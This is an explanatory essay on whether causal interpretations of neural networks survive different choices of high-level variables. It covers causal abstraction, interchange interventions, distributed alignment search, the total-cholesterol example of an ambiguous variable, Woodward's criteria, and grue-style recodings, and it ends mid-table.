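# Do causal interpretations of neural networks survive a different choice of high-level variables?

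## High-level variables and how a causal reading of a network is tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network by describing the computation inside it. Their explanations are usually causal: some internal quantity, such as whether two words in the input match, makes the network answer as it does, and changing that quantity would change the answer. Each explanation depends on which quantities researchers first choose to name. A network may contain a handful of internal numbers or many billions, and there are many ways to summarise them, so two researchers studying the same network may identify different causes. Philosophers of science call this the problem of variable choice. Neural networks are well suited to studying it because researchers can change any number inside one and observe the effect.

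### Networks as causal models

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (ReLU, a common choice, turns negative numbers into zero). The result is the input to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in its output list is a neuron. We can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

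A causal model is a set of variables together with a rule that computes each variable from its direct causes. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. A network already fits this definition, with neurons as the variables and weights that determine the rules, so in one sense all its causal facts are known, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. Researchers can also measure and alter every part of it exactly. But people can learn almost nothing from reading a table of weights, so researchers look for a second, much smaller causal model whose variables are concepts a person can follow. These concepts are called the high-level variables, and the network's activations are the low-level variables.

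Finding a concept in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Researchers often look for concepts by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network in which a probe succeeds even though the information it finds has no effect on the output. Interventions are therefore needed to establish whether the information a probe finds affects the output.

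### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction spells out when a small model is right about a large one. Take some intervention on the network. One route is to carry it out, let the network run, and then summarise the resulting state in high-level terms. The other is to translate the intervention into high-level terms first and carry it out on the small model. The two routes must end in the same place. In symbols, with L for the low-level model, H for the high-level one, τ for the function that summarises states and ω for the function that translates interventions:

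τ(L after intervention I) = H after intervention ω(I)

The abstraction is exact if the equation holds for every intervention that has a high-level translation. Real networks seldom meet that standard, so researchers measure how often or how closely the equation's two sides agree.

The equation puts few limits on the summary τ, which could compute each concept from the whole network. Constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2019, is stricter. It sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one per high-level variable, plus a leftover group that the summary ignores. The value of each high-level variable then depends only on its own group. The arrows between the groups can be far simpler than the network's connections. A network in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer may still have a high-level model with only three or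 four arrows.

### Swapping values in the equality task

A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists also use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects a, b, c and d, and the correct output is ((a=b)=(c=d)), which is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. The obvious high-level model computes two intermediate variables, the left equality (a=b) and the right equality (c=d), and then compares them.

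To test whether a network works this way, researchers use the interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace part of its activity with what that part would have been on a second input, the source. Suppose the base is (1,1,2,3), where the numbers stand for objects. Its left equality is true and its right equality is false, so the answer is False. Suppose the source is (4,5,6,6). Its left equality is false and its right equality is true, so the answer is also False. In the high-level model, moving the source's left equality into the base makes both equalities false. They now agree, so the network passes the test only if its output changes to True. It cannot pass by repeating the answer to either input, since both answers are False.

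One success could be luck, so researchers count over many swaps. The share in which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. Here are four swaps of the left equality, with the outputs of an imaginary network:

| Base | Source | Left equality, from source | Right equality, from base | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
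| (1,1,2,3) | (4,5,6,6) | false | false | True | True |
| (1,1,2,3) | (7,7,8,9) | true | false | False | False |
| (1,2,3,3) | (4,4,5,6) | true | true | True | True |
| (1,2,3,4) | (5,5,6,6) | true | false | False | True |

The network's output matches the prediction in three of the four cases, so the IIA is 0.75. In the last row, the output is the same as it would have been without the swap. When there are two possible outputs and they are about equally common, guessing gives an IIA of around 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means failure.

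In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer carry the left equality and the other four carry the right. With three possible objects there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping either variable alone, and 531,441 combinations for swapping both at once, each from its own source. The network matches the high-level model on all of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a perfect score for every variable means that all the possible interventions have the same effect at both levels. These interventions use only activity that some real input produces, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only final outputs.

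### From single neurons to subspaces

A hand-built network has its variables where the builder put them. In a trained network the first problem is to find them, and looking neuron by neuron can give the wrong verdict. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs turned through 20 degrees:

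h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, and this gives the correct answer on all four inputs.

Suppose h₁ represents the first input and h₂ the second. With base (0,1) and source (1,1), swapping in the first variable should make both inputs 1 and the output True. But h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, so they sum to 1.54 and the network outputs False. The other fifteen pairs of base and source pass, which gives the first variable a high IIA of 0.94, but exact abstraction permits no failures. Turning the axes back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂, each along a direction that combines both neurons. Swapping the first coordinate and turning the result back gives the neurons the values 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs True. All sixteen pairs now pass without any change to the network.

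Distributed alignment search (DAS), from the same paper, learns such a rotation. The researcher fixes a high-level model, picks a layer, and decides how many of the rotated dimensions each high-level variable gets. Each training step rotates the activations for the base and the source, swaps the chosen dimensions, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. The loss is the gap between the network's output and the output the high-level model predicts for the same swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce this loss, while the network's weights stay frozen. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. In the original, researchers had to find this by trial and error.

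The trained rotation is an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the network's activity to high-level variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define an alignment map as a reversible function on each layer's activations. The conditions for constructive abstraction then apply to the new coordinates instead of to the neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as one subspace (a flat slice of the activation space, such as a line or a plane) for each variable, plus a spare subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

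On a trained network for the equality task, DAS made a large difference. In their 2023 experiments Geiger and colleagues compared it with a brute-force search through groups of neighbouring neurons, and with the neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation. They also tried two other high-level models that solve the task perfectly. One keeps only the left equality as an intermediate variable, and the other keeps only the identity of the first object. These are the best IIA scores in the first layer:

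| High-level variables | DAS | Brute-force search | Closest neuron-aligned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the data used to train the rotation and are the best of three runs. Still, the last row shows that the method did not give every hypothesis a good score. Scores also depended on the layer. The model with both equalities scored at most 0.67 in the second layer and close to chance in the third.

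DAS relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of the activation space. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along an axis. Researchers moved away from neurons mainly because many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron helps represent several apparently unrelated concepts. A proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also gives an architectural reason. In some parts of a transformer, the design behind modern language models, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. In the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and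 add to, no operation singles out those axes, so a concept may lie in any direction.

The linear representation hypothesis has decent support. Simple linear probes work for many concepts, and adding a single direction to the activations can steer a model's behaviour. Clear exceptions include the "onion" representations that other researchers found in simple recurrent networks, which no rotation can separate. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Dropping it altogether is a problem because Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the alignment map, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm.

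Some recent work supports going back to neurons as the units for describing a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a transformer's feed-forward blocks give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for replacing neurons with learned features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons were readable to begin with. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative activity of a neuron, taken separately) have one main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's essay sets too loose a standard for a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to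 IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. They disagree partly about where to draw the boundary of a concept, which is a choice of variables.

### Three ways to choose other variables

The alternative variables may be coarser or finer than the original ones, recode them, or belong to a different algorithm. A causal claim is stable if it still holds when translated into the new variables. The requirements for stability differ in each case.

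Coarser variables leave out detail. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment in a constructive abstraction consists of three steps: dropping some variables, merging others into one, and merging values that don't need to be distinguished. The last step goes wrong if two low-level states count as the same high-level value but lead to different outputs, because setting the variable to that value then has no definite effect. A claim is stable under coarsening when all the states merged into one high-level value have the same effect on the outcome. Too much detail can also mislead. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson target, but naming crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

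In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues also used DAS to study BERT, a language model, on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A high-level variable for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. The researchers then searched inside that variable's subspace for a finer description and found that it split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. So the network held the two words at that point, and later layers could work out entailment from them. The claim that entailment drives the answer survives as a summary, but the network had not yet computed entailment at that layer. The same search on the equality network scored about 0.51, no better than chance, so the left equality did not break up into its objects.

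A recoding, such as the 20-degree rotation, loses no information, because each description can be recovered from the other. Geiger and colleagues prove that such a translation is always exact, provided that the interventions are translated along with the variables. This condition matters because changing one variable in the new description may change several in the old. In the small network above, setting the first rotated coordinate to 1 on the base (0,1) changes both neurons, from −0.34 and 0.94 to 0.60 and 1.28. A claim is stable under recoding when its translation is still true. However, the translation of a claim such as "this neuron alone carries the first input" may no longer name a single variable as the cause.

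If the new variables come from a different algorithm, there may be no way to translate between them and the old ones. For example, a network that adds three numbers x, y and z might compute x+y first and then add z, or compute y+z first and then add x (adapted from the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues). Both algorithms give the same output on every input, but they have different intermediate variables, and neither variable determines the other. For this kind of change, a claim is stable if it holds in every algorithm that passes the interventional test. The claim that increasing z by one increases the output by one is stable, but the claim that y affects the output only through x+y is not.

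The two accounts of the adding network need not conflict, however. Both are correct if one group of neurons holds x+y, another holds y+z, and the network adds the two and subtracts y. Replacing the first group's value with its value on a source input makes the output the source's x+y plus the base's z, as the first algorithm predicts. Replacing the second group's value instead makes the output the base's x plus the source's y+z, as the second algorithm predicts. Each algorithm is an exact constructive abstraction of the same network, and each assigns to its leftover group the neurons that hold the other's intermediate sum.

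Two descriptions conflict only if they predict different outputs for the same change to the same neurons. Suppose one researcher says a group of neurons stores x+y and another says the same group stores y+z. A single swap can decide between these claims. With the base (1,2,3) and the source (4,5,9), the first researcher expects an output of 12 and the second expects 15.

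## Total cholesterol: a variable that mixes two causes

The standard example of a merged variable with no definite effect comes from medicine, and Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, tell it as follows. Researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, so they recommend low-cholesterol diets. They do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and that LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. Two diets can lower the total equally but change the two kinds in different proportions, so trials of the diets disagree. (The case is hypothetical, and the genetic study that Kolata (2012), in *Doubt Cast on the 'Good' in 'Good Cholesterol'*, reported suggests that raising HDL may not protect the heart at all.)

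In a made-up example, total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL, and a person's risk score is LDL minus HDL. Someone with an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 200 and a risk of 100. Someone with 100 of each also has a total of 200, but a risk of 0. Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect on risk. Raising the second person's total by 20 could even move risk in either direction, up to 20 if the increase is all LDL or down to −20 if it is all HDL. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value it sets does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

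Their own version uses probabilities. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other, which gives four groups:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Heart disease affects about 48% of this population, and about 61% of the people whose total cholesterol is medium. But a drug that brings everyone to a medium total could produce a rate of 80% or 10%, depending on which kind of cholesterol it raises. Researchers running a randomised trial would learn the rate only for the drug they happened to use, and their data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to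 report the whole range of possible effects, or to answer "can't tell".

Total cholesterol can still be a good variable for some effects. A second example changes the probabilities so that heart disease depends only on the total. At the medium level, the chance of heart disease is 0.3 however a person reaches that level, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on Disease 1, an illness caused by HDL, because the chance of Disease 1 is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low.

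The same thing can happen in a neural network. Suppose a network computes LDL minus HDL, and a researcher's high-level model has total cholesterol as its only intermediate variable. An interchange intervention sets the total using the source input's mixture of LDL and HDL. Sources with (LDL, HDL) values of (150, 50) and (100, 100) both set the total to 200, but the network's outputs are 100 and 0, and no rule that uses only the total can predict both. The IIA will be below 1 if the researcher's sources include both mixtures. If they all have the same mixture, the test can miss the problem, as the drug trial did.

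### How the mixed variable misleads statistical searches

Researchers often have to infer causes from observations alone. One family of algorithms, which includes PC and FCI, tests which variables are statistically independent, both overall and among cases that share the same value of a third variable. The algorithms then keep the causal graphs that fit the results. They assume the causal Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables it doesn't affect give no further information about it. They also assume faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independencies beyond those the graph implies. This rules out effects that cancel exactly.

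*Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows how total cholesterol misleads these algorithms. Suppose that HDL causes Disease 1 and LDL causes Disease 2, and that researchers measure both diseases and total cholesterol, but not HDL or LDL separately. With Spirtes and Scheines's probabilities, half of all people have Disease 2, whether or not they have Disease 1. But among people with medium total cholesterol, about 49% of those with Disease 1 have Disease 2, compared with 78% of those without Disease 1. Everyone in this group has either high HDL or high LDL, but not both. Having Disease 1 suggests that their HDL is the one that is high, which makes Disease 2 less likely.

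When two variables are independent overall but related among cases that share a value of a third variable, the third is usually a common effect of the other two. The algorithm therefore identifies both diseases as causes of total cholesterol. In fact, each kind of cholesterol affects its corresponding disease, and neither disease affects total cholesterol.

Spirtes and Scheines considered a more cautious search that allows for ambiguous manipulations. With four measured variables (total cholesterol, heart disease and the two other diseases), there are twelve effects of changing one variable on another to determine. A search that assumes every manipulation is unambiguous returns "can't tell" for six of them and wrongly returns "no effect" for total cholesterol on Disease 1. The cautious search avoids this error but returns "can't tell" for ten.

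Casini and colleagues try to detect the bad variable directly. In their models, every ordinary variable has some random variation of its own, called a shock. Total cholesterol has none, because LDL and HDL determine it completely. If the two diseases really caused total cholesterol, it would normally also have a shock that reached neither disease. Independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources, can in principle recover which shocks reach which variables. Casini and colleagues prove that if the independence pattern points to a common effect, but the supposed effect has no shock of its own, it is an ill-defined mixture of two causes.

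The method works only if the shocks are non-Gaussian (not bell-shaped), and the proof covers only models without feedback loops, in which shocks add to the other influences. The cholesterol example also has four shocks but only three measured variables, and standard independent component analysis handles at most as many sources as measurements. Researchers must also have measured an effect of each hidden component. If they measure only dairy consumption (which raises LDL), total cholesterol and Disease 1, the method can rule out dairy as the ill-defined variable but cannot tell whether it is total cholesterol or Disease 1. Casini and colleagues prove these results mathematically but do not test the method on real data.

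### Woodward's criteria

In 2016 the philosopher James Woodward proposed criteria for choosing variables when the goal is to represent or explain causes. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven. Here is how total cholesterol fares on each, in the example where LDL and HDL act in opposite directions:

| Woodward's criterion | Total cholesterol |
|---|---|
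| There is a clear answer about what would happen if someone intervened on the variable | Fails: the answer depends on which kind of cholesterol changes |
| Manipulating it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest | Fails for heart disease and for both other diseases |
| It can, in principle, be manipulated independently of the other variables' values | Fails if LDL and HDL are in the same model, since they fix the total |
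| It satisfies the causal Markov condition | Fails: the two diseases remain related among people with the same total |
| It allows causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible | Fails: in the made-up formula, a total of 200 allows any risk from −200 to 200 |
| Its causal relationships are stable when background conditions change | Fails: its link with heart disease depends on the population's mix of LDL and HDL |
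| The resulting causal graph represents the dependencies accurately | Fails: a standard search makes the diseases causes of the total |

LDL and HDL, taken as two variables, pass every test in this example. But so can other variables. Take the made-up formula again and define a single variable, the balance, as LDL minus HDL. Setting the balance to 0 always gives a risk of 0, whether the person has 100 of each kind or 50 of each. For a study of heart disease alone, the balance meets Woodward's criteria as well as the two separate variables do. It fails once the study includes Disease 1, because a balance of 0 says nothing about how high HDL is. The criteria thus exclude the total without settling on one replacement, and which replacements remain depends on the effects under study. (Frederick Eberhardt's "green and grue" variables raise a similar problem for recodings.)

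The criteria can also be hard to apply outside such tidy examples. In *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, Greene (2020) argues that they are hard to apply in the social sciences, where concepts are often contested, and proposes a complementary framework.

### Proportionality

Another principle, proportionality, might decide between the balance and the two separate variables. It holds that a cause should be described with only as much detail as makes a difference to the effect. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* defends Woodward's version, which requires changes in the cause to correspond to changes in the effect. Total cholesterol is too coarse because it leaves out something that matters to the risk. The two separate variables are too fine, since LDL and HDL can both rise from 100 to 120 without changing the risk. The balance stays at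 0 in that case, so it is the proportional cause.

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that proportionality does not always give such a clear answer. Yablo's bird pecks at anything red. If the color variable has only two values, cyan and scarlet, then every change from cyan to scarlet makes the bird start pecking, and every change back makes it stop. This variable matches the pecking just as well as one with the values "red" and "not red", so proportionality gives no reason to prefer the red/not-red variable.

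McDonald replies that a variable's values must cover all the relevant possibilities. A paint chip could be beige, so "cyan or scarlet" is not a proper variable for paint chips in general. It would be a proper one near a factory that makes only those two colours. This preserves the preference for "red", but it makes the proportional cause depend on which alternatives a researcher takes seriously.

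Franklin-Hall had already considered this kind of requirement, that causes should exhaust the space of possibilities, and thinks it makes explanations so high-level that they are nearly empty. For example, we could say the bird pecks because it is "in a state that leads to pecking", which matches the effect perfectly but explains nothing. Franklin-Hall also tries balancing this requirement against stability, while keeping proportionality, and finds that the combination still doesn't yield the explanations scientists actually give.

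### Must a cause have well-defined interventions?

The cholesterol example and Woodward's criteria both suggest the rule that a variable should be used as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Researchers disagree about how much this rule excludes. The statistician Paul Holland argued that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes, which rules out attributes such as obesity or race. Judea Pearl is much more permissive. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he argues that causal relations exist whether or not anyone intervenes, and that sex is a cause because other variables, such as height, respond to it.

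Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, accepts the rule but reads it less strictly than Holland. For Dong, an intervention is well defined if the effect under study is definite and researchers can work it out from the intervention available to them. The effect must be definite under an ideal intervention, which overrides the variable's usual causes, affects the outcome only through that variable, and has no connection with the outcome's other causes. The ideal intervention need only be conceivable. For example, nobody can double the distance between the Earth and the Moon, but according to Newtonian mechanics, doing so would have a definite effect on the tides.

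With this definition Dong can separate two problems that look alike in the data. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that interventions on obesity are not well defined, because reducing it through exercise and reducing it through diet would lead to different death rates. Dong points out that exercise may also affect mortality in ways unrelated to obesity. If that explains the whole difference, researchers might be able to measure the side effect and subtract it, and obesity could still be treated as a cause. Total cholesterol has a deeper problem, since even an ideal intervention on it has no single effect on heart disease. Statistical adjustment can't fix this, because if researchers hold HDL constant, any change in the total is a change in LDL, and they are now studying LDL instead. Which problem obesity has depends on the physiology of fat tissue, and Dong leaves that question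 open.

An ideal intervention on a person's race might mean changing their genes, upbringing or ancestry, depending on what one thinks race is, and these changes could have very different effects. Dong therefore recommends against using race as a cause by default, and criticises Pearl for treating it like a biological attribute.

Dong thinks some ambiguity in a coarse variable is acceptable if the benefits outweigh it. Coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases than fine ones, and almost every high-level variable has somewhat different effects in different contexts. Biodiversity, for example, may be a well-defined cause of an ecosystem's stability if researchers compare only ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways. Dong therefore thinks we should ask whether to use a variable as a cause in a particular study, rather than whether it is a cause in general.

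### Choosing among the variables available

Researchers often choose variables for reasons unrelated to causes. Rice thinks this is usually justified, because scientists can only build models with the data, mathematical techniques and computing power they have. Rice calls this constraint the "tyranny of availability".

One of Rice's examples is a 2011 model of chronic wasting disease, an infection that spreads among mule deer. Martha Garlick and colleagues divided the landscape into blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because the available data were at that scale, and they didn't have to show that the blocks were natural units of deer ecology. They then averaged over the detail within each block, using a mathematical technique that had already worked on similar problems. This cut the time needed to simulate one year from 45 hours to 3.85 seconds.

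Rice turns such reasons into five criteria. Modellers should prefer variables that the available techniques require, that have worked on similar problems, that connect with models at other scales, that they can compare with data, and that save computation. Rice adds that calling certain variables the best should usually mean that they are the best of those scientists can currently use to build a working model.

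These criteria could favour total cholesterol if a laboratory measured nothing else. They would give a good reason to use it to predict heart disease, but its effect would still be ambiguous. Casini and colleagues note that economists face the same problem when statistical agencies publish only aggregates such as total imports. Rice's criteria therefore can't replace Woodward's when the aim is to find causes, but they help explain how researchers choose among the variables that Woodward's criteria do not rule out.

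*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a more radical version of this doubt to AI. It questions what well-defined intervention a researcher has in mind when claiming that one component of a language model "causes the model to be truthful", and argues that the choice of causal units is subjective. The cholesterol example supports only part of this. Researchers can choose to study total cholesterol, but their choice doesn't affect whether two ways of setting it to 200 lead to the same risk.

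## Recoded variables: which translations keep the causal claims

Total cholesterol is misleading because it discards information about how much is LDL and how much is HDL. Some causal claims don't survive a recoding either, even though a recoding discards no information.

Let X and N be independent random noise, and let Y = X + N. In a causal model with the variables X and Y, X causes Y. Now replace Y with V = Y − X. Adding X and V gives Y back, so the recoding is reversible. But V equals N, which is independent of X, so in a model with the variables X and V, neither variable causes the other.

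The two models can still be equivalent if researchers translate the interventions too, as Geiger and colleagues require. Here is what happens to the variables when X starts at 2 and N is 1:

| Action | X | Y | V = Y − X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Set X to 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Set Y to 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Set V to 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Setting Y to 5 makes V equal 3 here, but it would have made V equal 1 if X had started at 4. So "set Y to 5" translates as "set V to 5 minus whatever X is". This makes V depend on X, although the two were independent before, and doesn't fix V at one value. Similarly, "set V to 0" translates as "set Y to whatever X is", which changes Y's rule without fixing its value.

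The two models therefore conflict less than they seem to. Both imply that raising X by 1 raises X + V by 1, but only one has a variable for that sum. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) proposes that two models are equivalent when they agree on all the "essential" causal information their common variables can express. These models have only X in common, so this definition leaves almost nothing to compare.

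### Green, grue and linear models

In a 1955 book, the philosopher Nelson Goodman used a recoding to raise a puzzle about induction. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every green emerald seen so far is therefore also grue, yet nobody concludes that the unseen ones are blue.

In 2007, Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well, as Eberhardt (2016) explains in *Green and grue causal variables*. This suggests that no set is the "correct" one.

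Spirtes considered deterministic models. Eberhardt concedes that the equivalence looks somewhat forced in an example of this kind, where one variable stops having any influence after its initial action, so a critic might deny that it is a proper causal variable. But Eberhardt extends the result to linear structural equation models, a much more common type, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. These models can include feedback loops if the system settles into an equilibrium. If the original system settles, so does the recoded one, so we can't reject the new variables for making the system unstable.

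### Can interventions or simplicity decide?

Eberhardt then asks how far possible interventions, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help researchers choose between such sets of variables. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, but his criteria don't clearly favour either pair in the example with X, Y and V.

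We can't always choose between sets of variables by preferring the ones that match the actions available to us. In *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), Janzing and Mejia define a causal graph as valid only relative to a set of elementary actions, each of which changes how one variable behaves given its direct causes. Suppose a laboratory has one dial that shifts X and another that shifts N. The first dial changes X in both descriptions. The second changes how Y responds to X if we use X and Y, and changes V if we use X and V. Each dial directly affects a single variable in both descriptions, so these actions give us no reason to prefer one over the other.

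A researcher who can clamp Y at 5 has a reason to use X and Y rather than X and V. Clamping Y is an ordinary intervention in the model with X and Y. In the model with X and V, it makes two independent variables dependent, which researchers usually don't count as an intervention. The clamp doesn't refute that model, but the model makes no prediction about it.

Statistical methods don't settle the matter either. Janzing and Mejia discuss an example in which the variables count the balls with each label in an urn. If random generators choose the actions independently, LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers causes from data with non-Gaussian noise, finds the same graph that the actions define. But LiNGAM's result depends on which variables it is given. If X and N are non-Gaussian, it will find that X causes Y in data on X and Y, but no causal link in data on X and V. Independent component analysis,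 which Casini and colleagues used to detect badly defined variables, would recover X and N, which researchers could describe either as two unconnected variables or as the sources of X and Y.

Simplicity is a worse criterion if it means having fewer arrows. Take any model without feedback loops in which each variable equals some function of its direct causes plus its own independent noise. We can replace every variable with its noise term without losing information, because we can rebuild the original values one at a time, starting with the variables that have no causes. The noise terms are independent, so the new model has no arrows. A researcher who always preferred the model with the fewest arrows would conclude that nothing in the system causes anything else.

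### What counts as an intervention

To test a causal model by experiment, researchers must first agree on which actions count as interventions on which variables. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how this can go wrong with an imagined conversation between Omar and Sofia about two quantities, A and B. A model in which B is A plus noise fits the data as well as one in which A is B/2 plus noise.

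Sofia is sure that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A too. Omar makes B equal 5 another way, this time A keeps its old distribution, and Sofia takes this as proof. But Sofia accepted an experiment only when it gave the result she predicted, and someone who thought B caused A could have defended that view the same way.

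Jørgensen and colleagues define an interpretation as a rule that matches actions to interventions. A model is interventionally valid under an interpretation if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its interventions. Sofia's interpretation is circular because it counts an action as an intervention exactly when the result matches the model. They prove that every model that fits the observational data is valid under this interpretation, so no experiment can refute such a model.

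They also prove that avoiding the circle means giving up at least one of four reasonable requirements:

- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
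- An intervention doesn't create new dependencies between variables.

Any interpretation that meets all four requirements agrees with Sofia's for every action that changes the data. One alternative is to drop the second requirement and count an action as an intervention on B whenever it sets B as intended, even if it also changes A. Under this inclusive interpretation, Omar's first attempt counts as an intervention and refutes Sofia's model. But sensible models can also fail if an available action changes several of their variables at once.

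A compromise is to count only the simplest action that achieves the intended setting. If people in a study of smoking also start exercising to protect their hearts, their results don't show what smoking alone does. This seems right, but it requires a measure of simplicity, and whether a model is valid can depend on the measure chosen. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a person can walk to any of six positions. Positions 1 to 3 are on the left and 4 to 6 are on the right. The odd positions give a reward of +1 and the even ones give −1. A model in which the side causes the reward predicts that going left earns +1 two-thirds of the time. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, choosing evenly among the three left positions. But if the simplest way is the shortest walk, the model is wrong, because the person always goes to position 2, which is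 one step closer than the others, and always gets −1.

### Recodings that stay inside blocks

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determine which recodings preserve causal claims in constructive abstractions. They call the group of low-level variables behind each concept a block. Blocks are useful because some methods can identify which group of coordinates represents a factor, but not the individual coordinates within the group. Two training runs may therefore find the same blocks but different coordinates within them. Sparse autoencoders sometimes split one concept across several features, and their features can also vary between dictionaries.

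Zaghw and colleagues prove that a recoding T preserves every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks if and only if T = σ ∘ D, where D makes a reversible change inside each block and σ is a permutation that moves coordinates to new positions and carries the blocks along. If the blocks are (a, b) and (c, d), then replacing a and b with a + b and a − b preserves every such abstraction. Replacing a with a + c mixes the blocks, so it breaks at least one abstraction.

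Recodings of this form are safe because we can still read a concept from the new variables and intervene on its block. To read the concept, we find where its block has moved, undo the change inside it and apply the old summary. Setting the whole original block to a fixed value is equivalent to setting the moved block to the corresponding fixed value.

To prove the other half, Zaghw and colleagues consider an abstraction in which each high-level variable is all of one block. A recoding that preserves this abstraction must let us compute each original block from a single group of new coordinates. Since the whole recoding is reversible, the translation of each block must be too, so the recoding has the form in the theorem.

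The simplest unsafe recoding uses exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which is 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. It replaces the bits (x₁, x₂) with y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and y₂ = x₂. With suitable labels, this is Goodman's recoding. Let x₁ be 0 for green and 1 for blue, and let x₂ be 0 if someone has observed the emerald and 1 if nobody has. Then y₁ is 0 for grue and 1 for its counterpart, "bleen":

| Emerald | x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂ | New label |
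|---|---|---|---|
| Green, observed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Grue |
| Green, unobserved | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Bleen |
| Blue, observed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Bleen |
| Blue, unobserved | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | Grue |

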